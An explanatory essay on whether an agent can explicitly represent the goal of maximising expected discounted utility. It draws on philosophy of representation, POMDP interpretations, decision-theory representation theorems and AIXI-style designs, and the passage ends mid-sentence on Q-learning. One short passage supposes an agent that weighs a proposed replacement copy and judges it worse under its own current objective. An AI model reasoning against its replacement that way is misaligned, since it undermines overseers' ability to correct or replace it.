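# Can an agent explicitly represent the goal of maximising its expected discounted future utility?

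## The objective, and what it means for an agent to contain it

Economists, decision theorists and many artificial intelligence researchers define a rational agent as one that maximises its expected discounted future utility. Such an agent assigns a number to how good each future moment would be, gives later moments less weight, adds up the results, averages over the possible outcomes, and takes the course of action with the highest total. The definition applies to people saving for retirement as well as to robots and game-playing programs.

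An agent can fit that definition without containing it, just as planets follow Newton's equations without containing them. Agents are a harder case than planets because many of them do hold goals. For example, a delivery robot stores its destination in memory and will drive somewhere else if someone overwrites it. The question is whether an agent could hold this whole objective in the same way, or whether the objective is always found only in the machinery that runs the agent or in an observer's mind. The answer depends on what the objective consists of and on what it takes for a system to represent something explicitly, which philosophers dispute.

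### The formula and its parts

An agent, here, is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule, however implemented, that takes its history or present state to its next action. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical feedback, each time step also comes with a reward, which is a single number. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe the usual reading of this set-up: the reward function represents the agent's goal, and the goal is to maximise some accumulation of reward, typically the expected discounted sum. For an agent that acts at steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, that sum is

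E[Σ γ^t r_t]

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. E is the expected value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities. The objective is to follow the policy that makes the whole quantity largest.

Economists often let time run continuously and write an integral instead:

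E[∫ e^(−ρt) u(t) dt]

In the integral, u(t) is the rate at which utility arrives at time t, and ρ is the discount rate. If γ = e^(−ρΔt), where Δt is the length of a step, the sum approaches the integral as the steps shrink. This is because step k begins at time kΔt, so its discount γ^k equals e^(−ρkΔt), and its reward is roughly u(t)Δt. With steps one unit long, γ = 0.9 corresponds to ρ of about 0.105. An income of 1 per unit of time, for ever, is then worth 10 if it arrives at the start of each unit, 9.74 if 0.5 arrives at the start of each half-unit, and 9.49 if it flows continuously. The choice between the two forms makes no difference to questions of representation, and the sum is easier to work with.

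A utility function assigns each outcome or history a number for how good it is. The discounted sum of rewards is one utility function over histories. A value function gives the expected discounted sum of future rewards from a given state, or from a given state and action.

Most of the goals that people talk about are subgoals, conditions that an agent pursues because reaching them should help it achieve another goal. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and who, to stay motivated, tries to beat the previous day's time. The top-level objective is the goal at the end of any such chain, which the agent pursues for its own sake.

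Suppose an agent must choose between two jobs. Job A pays 1 at every step from now on. Job B pays 12 once, one step from now, and then nothing. Let the reward simply be the pay. At γ = 0.9, job A is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and job B is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the agent should take B. At γ = 0.95 job A is worth 20 and job B 11.4, so it should take A. The switch comes at a γ of about 0.908. (There is another at about 0.092, since an agent that impatient cares for little beyond the present step, when only A pays.)

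The objective has five parts: utility, discounting, summing over time, expectation and maximisation. Each is a separate choice, and changing any one can change what the agent does, even when the others that still apply stay the same.

| Part changed, starting from γ = 0.9 | Job A | Job B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10.8 | B |
| Utility: reward is the square root of pay | 10 | 3.12 | A |
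| Discounting: γ is 0.95 | 20 | 11.4 | A |
| Summing: long-run average per step, no discount | 1 | 0 | A |
| Expectation: B's employer defaults one time in twenty, and the agent goes by the worst case | 10 | 0 | A |
| Maximisation: accept the first offer worth at least 9 | 10 | 10.8 | Whichever comes first |

If the agent had averaged over the default, job B would have been worth 10.26 and stayed ahead. Abel and Ho's list of ways to write goals includes average reward, risk-sensitive goals and satisficing (settling for good enough), so none of these variants is unusual.

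Abel and Ho treat rewards as atoms and value as the result of combining them across time and across possible outcomes. This suggests how an agent could contain only part of the objective, by holding the rewards in memory while the rule for combining them is elsewhere.

It also means that we can't find the objective just by looking for particular numbers, because the numbers mean nothing on their own. If the employers quoted pay in pennies, the jobs would be worth 1,000 and 1,080, and the agent would choose exactly as before. Abel and Ho put this in terms of a classical result of von Neumann and Morgenstern, that a preference of the right kind fixes a utility function only up to rescaling and shifting. For Abel and Ho, a reward function gets its meaning from the preference it represents, which is a ranking of policies. Finding "10.8" in a machine's memory would therefore tell us very little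 unless we knew what the machine does with it.

### A chess program and its queen

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program represented other things, but nothing in it meant "I should get my queen out early". Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, uses this story to ask what the remark could describe inside such a system.

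Cummins first sets aside the text of the program, because what matters is which representations exist in the system while it runs. A chess program might contain no rule about queens, only a rule to construct, in certain circumstances, the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances tend to arise early in the game, the running system will regularly construct the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN. Cummins rightly calls that case boring, because the goal is still explicit even though the system only constructs it at run time. He is interested in cases where the system never constructs such a token.

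One possibility is that the information lies in the flow of control. A circuit tester might check the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is fine, even if nothing in its memory records this. Cummins calls this control-implicit information. A chess program could bring its queen out early in a similar way. It might consider its pieces from lowest rated to highest, moving to the next only when it finds no acceptable move, and its scoring might favour aggression because its designer had the middle and end game in mind. Few opening moves are aggressive enough, so the program would reach the queen far too soon. Likewise, an agent that reaches the instruction TAKE B only after a comparison has favoured B has, at that moment, the information that B is worth more, even if it hasn't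 stored that conclusion.

Cummins's other possibility, domain-implicit information, puts part of the information outside the system. Directions from your house to his might consist only of left turns, right turns and counts of intersections. They would get you there, but comparing them with similar directions to his friend Paul's house wouldn't tell you whether the two men live in the same place. You would have to walk the routes or trace them on a map. A chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early could be domain-implicit too. Its tactics for controlling the centre are poor, good opponents exploit them, and the queen comes out because nothing else can protect the knights. Cummins remarks that if anyone has the goal of an early queen, it is the opponent. Similarly, an agent that always accepts the first job advertised would choose perfectly well in a town where employers happened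 to post jobs in order of discounted value, but it would lose the objective in another town because the ordering is not part of the agent.

The most important case for objectives is a program that does contain a rule to deploy the queen early, as an instruction it executes. Cummins says that the programmer believed the queen should be deployed early, but the program does not believe this. It merely executes the rule, as a rubber band "executes" the rule that it should stretch when pulled. By contrast, the program does represent the position of the pieces, since it builds and keeps a record of the board and uses it to work out a move. Cummins's conditions for counting a representation as knowledge or belief are that it exists in the running system, is available as a premise in reasoning, and can be assessed by the system against evidence. The last condition fits goals badly, since evidence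 does not bear on a goal as it bears on a board position, but the condition of being available for reasoning applies to goals without difficulty.

Cummins argues that a program stored on a disk inside the machine represents the rule to the interpreter, the separate software that reads and runs the file, but not to the chess player, which never reads it. This seems right. If so, a learning agent does not represent the objective just because its source file contains the formula for the discounted sum. For the file to count, the agent would have to be able to open it and reason from its contents.

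Cummins uses the example of a system that repairs appliances to show when it matters in practice where a rule is stored. A novice knows that an appliance will not start if it is unplugged, and infers that the plug is worth checking. An expert simply has the rule to check the plug whenever an appliance won't start. Cummins argues that these are different pieces of knowledge, and that a system that has to infer what to do will be slower and make different mistakes. The expert's rule can itself be either an entry in memory or an instruction in the program. In a footnote, Cummins says this difference matters only if the system is to alter its own rules, in which case they have to be in memory. The difference is therefore minor for an ordinary repair system, but central for an agent that might revise or protect its own objective.

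Some philosophers use the word "representation" more broadly. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, builds on Dennett's distinction between three styles of representation. A system represents something explicitly when it stores a physical token that it can interpret and use. It implicitly represents whatever follows logically from its explicit tokens, and tacitly represents what its construction enables it to do. Dennett's example is a pocket calculator, which gives 4 for 2 + 2 without looking up any rule of arithmetic, because engineers arranged its circuits to conform to the rules. A calculator that used a lookup table would rely on explicit representations instead. Spitzer argues that the circuitry is a genuine representation, because it carries information about how to do arithmetic and has the function of carrying it.

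If Spitzer is right, a machine with circuits for comparing discounted sums tacitly represents how to maximise them. Cummins would agree that the information is in the machine but deny that the machine knows it. For the question of explicit representation, this disagreement is mostly about terminology, because on both accounts the machine cannot use the rule for maximising the sums as a premise.

### How readily the system can use it

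The cognitive scientist David Kirsh judged whether information is explicit almost entirely by how available it is for reasoning, rather than by whether it is stored. In *Mental Explicitness*, Steiner (2005) quotes Kirsh's view, from a 1990 paper, that explicitness "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed, retrieved" or otherwise put to use. On this view, explicitness comes in degrees and depends on the system using the information. For example, a memory might hold the value of job A at γ = 0.9 as the numeral 10, as 1/(1 − 0.9), which takes a subtraction and a division to work out, or as an infinite sum. Given the sum, a system that can only add terms one at a time will have 6.5 after ten terms and about 9.95 after fifty, and will never reach 10. A system that knows the formula for a geometric series can get 10 from the same sum almost at once.

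The formula E[Σ γ^t r_t] therefore states the agent's goal very explicitly but leaves its next action very implicit, while an entry reading TAKE B states the action explicitly and leaves the goal implicit.

Kirsh's strict standard for full explicitness requires the system to be able to read the symbol in constant time, that is, within a fixed number of operations. Hadley (1995), in *The "explicit-implicit" distinction*, objects that this rules out virtually every sentence of natural language as an explicit representation, presumably because longer sentences take longer to process. This is a serious problem for the standard, because most people would say that "maximise your discounted reward", written out in English, states a goal explicitly.

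The philosopher Jerry Fodor held nearly the opposite view, that a mind explicitly represents something when the form of a symbol inside it encodes that thing, whether or not the rest of the mind can access the symbol. Steiner doubts that brains contain such tidy symbols, but he also thinks that the emphasis on access confuses what a system can access with what it contains. Information can be physically present and drive behaviour while locked inside one module, a part of a mind whose contents other parts cannot inspect. Such information would not count as explicit under a pure access test. Steiner instead requires a distinct structure whose function, when it occurs, is to carry the content. The structure may be spread over many neurons, so long as it does not coincide completely with the structure that carries something else.

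The two camps use "explicit" for different properties, and a real agent can have one without the other. For example, a reward function that steers behaviour from inside a sealed module is present as data, but the agent cannot reason about it. It is better to name each case separately than to argue over which one counts as "explicit".

### Four grades

An *ascribed* objective is one that an observer attributes to an agent because it fits the agent's behaviour, whatever is inside. An agent whose only reflex is to take whichever job pays more at the next step will take B. An observer who says that it maximises discounted pay at γ = 0.9 will predict this choice correctly, but so will one who says γ = 0.5, and nothing inside the agent makes one of them right. Such attributions leave open how the behaviour comes about, but they can still help explain it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial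 Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers argues that a system can have attitudes such as belief and desire even if nobody built it around them, and that these attitudes would remain a central tool for explaining it.

An *executed* objective is one that the agent's program carries out without holding a statement of it that the agent can read. For example, a circuit might multiply any steady wage by 10, multiply any payment due at the next step by 0.9, and take the job with the larger result. Unlike the reflex, it chooses correctly for all wages and payments of these two kinds, because it compares discounted sums. But the 10 and the 0.9 are built into the wiring, so if γ ought to be 0.95, an engineer has to rebuild the circuit.

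In a third agent, some component of the objective is a *stored part*, kept as data that the agent uses. For example, the agent might keep the two pay schedules and γ = 0.9 in memory, where a fixed procedure reads them. Changing γ to 0.95 would then make the agent switch from B to A. Which part is stored matters a good deal, because an agent that stores only the final values, 10 for A and 10.8 for B, has no γ to change and will keep taking B until something recomputes the table. Neither agent stores an instruction to sum, average and maximise, since the procedure carries out those steps. Stored and executed parts usually occur together, so a single agent can fall under more than one grade.

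A *stated* objective is an expression of all five parts that the agent can read, reason from and apply to itself. An agent with one can work out, before anyone changes its memory, that it would switch jobs if γ rose past 0.908. It can also consider a proposal to replace it with a copy whose γ is 0.95, and calculate that the copy would take job A and that this would be 0.8 worse under its current objective. None of the other three agents can formulate the question of whether such a replacement would be worse.

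Even an explicit instruction stored in memory, such as "choose the policy with the highest total", has no effect until some procedure reads it and acts on it. That procedure cannot depend on a further instruction to follow the first. Lewis Carroll made this point with a story in which a tortoise keeps demanding that Achilles write down one more rule of inference. Steiner notes that Fodor and his allies, the firmest believers in explicit symbols, accept that the rules have to be hardwired at some level. An agent with a working stated objective therefore also has machinery that executes it, and the two can differ. If the stated objective sets γ to 0.95 but the machinery uses 0.9, the agent will report that job A is better but take job B.

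## Agents that maximise discounted reward without containing the objective

A machine can make the best possible choices without containing a statement of its objective or even any rewards. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) define exactly when an observer may describe such a machine as maximising expected discounted reward. They assume the observer knows how the machine works physically, and ask whether the observer can consistently attribute beliefs and a goal to its physical states.

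### Reading beliefs and a goal into a machine

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem with a hidden state. The state changes with probabilities that depend on the agent's actions, and at each step the agent receives an observation that carries some information about the state. The reward depends on both the state and the action. For example, a company deciding which version of its product to market may not know whether consumers prefer its brand, but it can see whether they buy.

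The usual way to solve a POMDP is to replace the hidden state with a belief b, which gives a probability for each possible hidden state, and to update b by Bayes' rule after every observation. The value of a belief then satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(b) = max over actions a of [ r(b, a) + γ E V(b′) ]

Here r(b, a) is the average reward for action a under belief b, b′ is the belief after the next observation, and E averages over the possible next observations. Any action that achieves the maximum is optimal. This equation contains all five parts of the objective, though the sum is implicit because V is defined recursively.

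Biehl and Virgo's definition has four ingredients:

1. A machine. It has an internal state, which changes (possibly at random) with each input, and an output that depends only on the internal state. Inputs will play the part of observations and outputs the part of actions.
2. A POMDP and an interpretation map ψ, both of which the observer supplies. The map takes each internal state m to a belief ψ(m) about the POMDP's hidden state.
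3. Consistency with Bayes' rule. If input i takes the machine from m to m′, then ψ(m′) must be the belief that results from starting with ψ(m), allowing for the effect of the machine's output, and learning i. Inputs that have no chance of occurring in the POMDP are exempt.
4. Optimal output. In every state m, the machine's output must be the optimal action for the belief ψ(m).

If a machine passes, Biehl and Virgo call the pair of machine and POMDP an agent. The POMDP doesn't have to match the machine's real surroundings, so a machine with a badly wrong model can still pass if it updates and acts correctly according to that model. The machine never receives the rewards, which exist only in the observer's mathematics. The definition requires exact Bayesian updating, so a machine that only approximates Bayes' rule fails.

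### Sondik's machine

Biehl and Virgo take their example from a problem that the operations researcher Edward Sondik solved in the 1970s. It has two hidden states, two actions and two observations. The machine's internal state is one number, m, between 0 and 1, and the interpretation map treats m as the probability that the hidden state is state 1. The output is 1 when m is below 0.1188 and 2 when it is above. Fixed formulas determine how m changes. For instance, when the output is 1, input 1 replaces m with

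15/(6m + 20) − 1/2

which takes m from 0 to 0.25.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. At m = 0 the hidden state is certainly state 2. Under action 1, the POMDP moves from state 2 to either state with probability 1/2. Observation 1 then has a probability of 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. The probability of state 1, given observation 1, is therefore

(1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 3/5) = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25

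At 0.25 the output is 2. If input 2 comes next, m falls to about 0.110 and the output returns to 1.

The payoffs are these:

| Hidden state | Cost of action 1 | Cost of action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | −4 | −3 |

Biehl and Virgo label the figures as rewards, but the machine's outputs make sense only if the figures are costs, so that the reward is minus the cost. Sondik's own paper, *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (1978), treats the problem as one of discounted costs.

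If only the present step counted, action 1 would have an expected cost of 4m − 4(1 − m) = 8m − 4, and action 2 would have an expected cost of −3(1 − m) = 3m − 3. Action 1 would therefore be better whenever m was below 0.2. The optimal switching point is lower because the actions also affect the next hidden state and how informative the next observation is.

The machine contains neither the costs nor a discount factor. Hansen uses the same problem in *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs* to demonstrate a faster way of solving POMDPs, and gives the discount factor as 0.9. That value can't be recovered from the machine, because the four costs and γ affect only one number in it, 0.1188. The machine doesn't execute the objective either, since it compares m with a constant and never compares discounted sums. Sondik did the maximising beforehand, and an observer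 who calls the machine a maximiser is ascribing an objective to it.

The example also contains a mistake. Biehl and Virgo's machine switches at m = 0.1188, which is right for Hansen's version of the data, where action 1's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 are the other way round. With Biehl and Virgo's probabilities, the costs above and γ = 0.9, the switching point should be about 0.164, so their machine gives the wrong output whenever m lies between the two numbers. Changing one constant fixes this, but nobody could find the error by examining the machine alone, because it contains no costs to check the outputs against.

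An observer could just as well keep the same machine and change the costs. If action 1 cost 7.42 instead of 4 in hidden state 1, and γ were 0, the average costs would be 11.42m − 4 and 3m − 3, which are equal at m = 0.1188. The same machine, with the same beliefs, therefore optimises perfectly for the short term under one set of costs and slightly imperfectly for the long term under another.

### Every system has some interpretation

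In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) study which systems have such an interpretation at all. They describe a system purely by its behaviour, meaning the probabilities of its outputs after any sequence of inputs. An observer imagines an environment for the system, with a success signal that the system can't see. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the probability of succeeding at least once. This goal is simpler than discounted reward, but it raises the same question about what an observer may ascribe to a system.

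Every system has a permissible interpretation, but it may be a trivial one, such as that success is impossible whatever the system does, which makes all behaviour equally good. A deterministic system always has an interpretation under which its actual behaviour is the only optimal one. The observer supposes that success stays possible while the system does exactly what it does, and that any departure makes success impossible. For example, a stone can be interpreted as lying still because it would fail if it moved. A system that acts at random can't be uniquely optimal, because it mixes deterministic behaviours that would each do as well. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a companion paper, gives the proofs.

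McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". Some goal always makes a system's behaviour optimal, so checking for one can't pick out the agents in the world. They also admit that their framework can't rank interpretations, and they doubt that interpretations like the stone's would often be useful. So the theorem shows that consistency is too easy a test, not that all ascriptions are equally good.

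Another of their examples shows why it is hard to ascribe beliefs to an agent first and work out its goal afterwards. An agent enters environment X if it succeeds at the first step and environment Y if it fails. It can't tell which one it is in, but X has a probability of 0.9. Action A brings success in X, and action B brings success in Y. Since one success is enough, the agent should take B, because A could only help if it had already succeeded. An observer who assumed that the agent wanted to succeed from now on would see it take B and wrongly conclude that it thought Y more likely.

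### What the classical theorems prove about preferences

Decision theorists often support talk of utility functions with representation theorems, which start from an agent's preferences. Buchak's *Decision Theory* describes the two most famous. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved one of them in 1944, for an agent that compares lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. If the agent's preferences obey certain axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. One of the axioms is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

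An observer can work out an agent's utility function from its preferences. The observer assigns the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. If the agent is indifferent between a third outcome and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the third outcome has a utility of 0.7.

Leonard Savage extended the idea in 1954 to agents that don't know the probabilities. His agent compares acts, whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. For example, breaking a sixth egg into an omelette makes a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and ruins the omelette if it is rotten. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts obey his axioms, they determine both its probabilities and its utilities.

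Neither theorem has a premise about how the agent arrives at its preferences, so neither supports a conclusion about it. An agent might look up its preferences in an enormous list of pairs that contains no numbers, and it would satisfy the axioms as long as the list did. An entry on Encyclopedia.com, also called *Decision Theory*, presents expected utility as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures. Rational agents need only act as if they maximised it.

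An agent's preferences don't determine the form of its calculation either. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that preferences which satisfy the axioms also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Suppose an agent rates how likely things are from 1 (impossible) to 10 (certain). If it subtracts 1 from each rating, divides by 9 and weights each utility by the result, it will rank every option just as an ordinary maximiser does. A later paper, *Realism and representations in decision theory*, discusses when such alternatives describe a different psychology and when they describe the same one in different notation. The scale from 1 to 10 seems to differ only in notation, as Celsius does from Fahrenheit, but the list of pairs is a different mechanism.

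Philosophers disagree about what this means for utility. Buchak distinguishes the view that utility is only a convenient way to summarise preferences from the view that it is psychologically real, like strength of desire. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that the theorems can't establish what degrees of belief and utilities are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* accept that an agent's actual beliefs and desires might be quite different from those the theorem yields, but suggest that the best explanation of such orderly preferences is that the agent really has those beliefs and desires. This inference is reasonable for people, who can also tell us what they want, but poor for Sondik's machine, whose orderly behaviour is best explained by somebody having solved the problem in advance.

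### How little a choice reveals

Discounted rewards, like utility functions, can be rescaled and shifted without changing which policy is best. Suppose an agent is choosing between job A (which pays 1 at every step) and job B (which pays 12 once, at the next step), and its reward is double its pay, plus 3 at every step whatever it does. At γ = 0.9, job A is worth 50 and job B 51.6, so the agent still takes B. Some less uniform changes, known as reward shaping, also leave the best policy unchanged.

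The discount factor is no easier to recover. Job B is better for every γ between about 0.092 and 0.908, so an agent's choice of B rules out only extreme patience and extreme impatience.

A more careful observer could vary job B's payment until the agent was indifferent. For γ = 0.9 that payment is about 11.11, since 0.9 × 11.11 ≈ 10. An agent with γ = 0.1 is indifferent at the same payment, because it then values both jobs at about 1.11. To tell the two agents apart, the observer would have to try another kind of offer, such as a choice between 1 now and 2 at the next step, where only the agent with γ = 0.9 would wait.

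Even then, the observer has to know what the agent believes. *How memory architecture affects learning in a simple POMDP* (2021) restates a known result that discounting by γ is equivalent to not discounting in a world that has a probability of 1 − γ, at each step, of resetting to its starting point. Imagine an agent that gives all future pay equal weight but expects a 10% chance at every step that the arrangement will end. It reaches the next step with probability 0.9, so it values job A at 10 and job B at 10.8. An agent that discounts by γ = 0.9 would assign the same values if it were certain that the arrangement would continue.

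Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. McGregor and colleagues note that the problem is underspecified even though researchers usually assume the environment is known. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, review the conditions under which experiments could identify an agent's goal. The agent would have to observe everything, maximise its utility optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter would have to be free to design those environments. They think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. They also cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues that there is a limit to what an observer can infer when the agent's internal model of the world differs from the world.

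### Whether a good fit is enough

This ambiguity would not trouble Dennett. His intentional stance consists of treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires when this predicts its behaviour better than physics does. A stone is a poor candidate for agency because ascribing goals to it doesn't improve predictions. Several ascriptions may predict a system's behaviour equally well, and on this view no further fact makes one of them the true one. Donald Davidson, however, argued in 1963 that the reasons for which someone acts are causes of the action. Anyone who follows Davidson will want to find a goal inside the agent that helps cause its behaviour.

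A follower of Dennett can say that more behaviour would separate the impatient agent from the one that fears a sudden end, since reassuring news about the future would change only the fearful agent's choices. That seems a good reply, but it helps less with Sondik's machine and a rival machine that stores the costs and γ and recalculates its switching point at every step. The two machines would produce the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs. An engineer could change the rival's behaviour by editing its stored costs, but Sondik's machine has no costs to edit. Editing memory is not an input, so no test of inputs and outputs could reveal this difference.

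The dispute matters to people who try to measure goals in AI systems. In 2024 MacDermott and colleagues proposed that a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that its behaviour is what one would predict if it were maximising that function. A mouse that heads steadily for the cheese in a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low. Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that no such measure can be objective. If the maze has no cheese in it, wandering is as optimal as anything else. It is also unclear whether a mouse that runs to the cheese wants that piece of cheese, any cheese or just something to eat. With two mice, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become intractable.

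The empty maze is a bad test, but an experimenter can put cheese in it. The difficulty with two mice is that the quantity takes a lot of computation, but it can still be objective. The objection about what exactly the mouse wants is more serious, because it is the same problem as the range of γ. More mazes would rule out some candidate goals, but others would always fit all the mazes so far.

Rajcic and Søgaard are just as sceptical about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the classifiers might be to blame, but they think the deeper reason is that networks don't encode goals directly, since very different weights can do the same job. The experiment can't support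 that conclusion, because giving the networks data from both tasks and seeing which they classified correctly would have sorted most of them. So the weights contained the information, but in a form these classifiers couldn't extract.

Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about the environment is better. A mouse that responds only to yellow things would still find cheese in a maze where cheese is the only yellow thing, so whether it has the goal of finding cheese depends partly on the maze. They recommend observing systems in realistic simulations instead of trying to detect goals, but they don't object to researchers using the existing measures as rough tools if they are open about the assumptions.

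Arghal and colleagues agree that behaviour is not enough, but they would add internal evidence. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, a series of mazes in text form and compared its moves with the shortest route to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The model might have a minor goal of collecting keys, or it might be confused about what the key was for, and we can't tell which from its moves alone.

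They also trained probes, which are classifiers that decode information from a network's internal activity, to reconstruct the model's map of the maze. The maps were coarse, but they showed roughly where the model and the goal were, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with them. An observer can use such a map to judge whether a move was sensible given what the model represented, as well as in the real maze. This makes it easier to tell a mistaken belief from a different goal.

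If the only reward is at the goal square, the shortest route is optimal for every discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1, because each extra step multiplies the reward by γ once more. So even if a model has a flawless map and never takes a wrong turn, an observer could ascribe any of those discount factors to it.

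## Where each part of the objective sits in standard agent designs

Sondik's machine contains no part of the objective because somebody solved its problem in advance. Most standard designs contain more of it. Each of the five parts (utility, discounting, summing, expectation and maximisation) may be in data the agent reads, in instructions it carries out, or only in the training that produced it, and some designs lack a part altogether. One way to locate a part is to ask what an engineer would have to do to change it: edit a number in memory, rewrite the program, or retrain the agent.

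### Searching every possible future

The most direct design works out the whole objective afresh at every decision. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, builds such an agent from three separate components: a utility function u, a discount factor γ, and a model ρ that gives the probability of each observation. If h is the history of actions and observations so far, the agent computes

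v(h) = u(h) + γ max over actions a of v(ha)

v(ha) = Σ over observations o of ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

Here ha is the history followed by action a, and hao adds the next observation. The agent takes the action with the highest v(ha). Hibbard compares this to a giant chess game in which the agent and its environment take turns. The agent maximises value on its own turns and averages it over the possible observations on the environment's turns.

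In the earlier example, job A pays 1 at every step, and job B pays 12 once, at the next step. Hibbard restricts utilities to the range from 0 to 1, so utility here is pay divided by 12. At γ = 0.9, job A is worth 0.833 and job B 0.9. If an engineer changes the stored γ to 0.95, the values at the next decision are 1.667 and 0.95, and the agent takes A. It needs no new experience, because u and ρ are still in memory.

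The agent has to look far enough ahead. In the original units, the first n steps of job A are worth 20(1 − 0.95^n) at γ = 0.95, which passes job B's 11.4 only when n reaches 17. An agent that stopped at 16 steps would take B, so cutting the search short changes the objective the agent carries out. Long searches take a lot of computation, because even with only two actions and two observations at each step, there are about 17 billion different histories of 17 steps.

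Hibbard's agent needs a model of its environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter (2012) describes in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, begins without one. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler environments more weight, and shifts the weights as evidence comes in. At each step t it takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t. Its rule, in the version with discounting, is

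a_t = argmax over a_t of Σ_(e_t) max_(a_t+1) Σ_(e_t+1) … max_(a_m) Σ_(e_m) [ r_t + γ r_(t+1) + … + γ^(m−t) r_m ] × Σ_ν w_ν ν(e_t … e_m | h, a_t … a_m)

Here m is the last step of the agent's life, ν is a possible environment, and w_ν is its current weight. The final term is the probability of a sequence of percepts under ν, given the history and the agent's actions. The square bracket contains the discounted sum of rewards, the sums over percepts and environments take its expectation, and "max" and "argmax" select the actions.

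The order of these operations matters. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) prints the sum over environments outside the later maximisations, which would let the agent choose its later actions separately for each environment, as if it were about to find out which one it was in. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in either of two towns. At the next step it will earn a reward of 1 if it turns left in the first town or right in the second. Without a map, its expected reward is 0.5. The misplaced sum gives 1 even without a map, so an agent that used it would assign no value to getting one.

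AIXI has no utility function of its own, because its rewards come from outside. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that AIXI gives prior probabilities to reward functions as well as to environments, so it learns what earns reward as part of learning about the world. The designer, however, has to specify a time horizon or a discounting scheme. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI by replacing the discounted sum with other utility functions over histories, partly because people may want to specify an agent's utility function themselves.

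The generalisation brings out a choice that the ordinary sum hides. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a finite time, which researchers sometimes interpret as a chance that the agent will die. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which the reward at step t is weighted by 1/2^t. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it there is a 50% chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1, and always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3. If we subtract 2 from every reward, always choosing action 1 is worth −1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 0, so the agent should choose the dangerous action. The sum implicitly gives death a value of 0 because it has no terms after death, and whether 0 is good or bad depends on the other rewards.

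Hutter says that logical reasoning plays no direct role in his theory. AIXI therefore executes the objective without using the formula as a premise. It could do this only in theory, because no computer can run it exactly, as Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of AIXI*. A variant called Self-AIXI, discussed in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), maximises only over its present action and predicts its later actions instead of searching for the best ones. If it predicts that it will choose badly later, it picks the present action that is best given those later choices.

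### Storing values instead of recomputing them

Many histories lead to the same situation, so an agent can save work by storing one value for each state. In a problem without hidden states, the Bellman equation applies to states instead of beliefs:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ after taking action a in state s. Value iteration starts with a guess for every state, such as 0, and repeatedly replaces each V(s) with the right-hand side of the equation. Each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less. With γ = 0.9, the stored value of working in job A goes from 0 to 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on towards 10. The value of reaching job B's payday is 12 after one round. Once the values have converged, A is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 at the point of choice, and B is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8.

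An agent that keeps its rewards, probabilities and γ can rerun the method whenever one of them changes. Stored values alone are not enough, because they were calculated with the old γ. If an engineer changed γ to 0.95 in the final comparison but left the stored values unchanged, the agent would calculate 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5 for A and 0.95 × 12 = 11.4 for B. It would choose B, although A is now worth 20.

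Q-learning does without the probabilities. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the value of taking that action and choosing well afterwards. After each step of experience it adjusts one entry:

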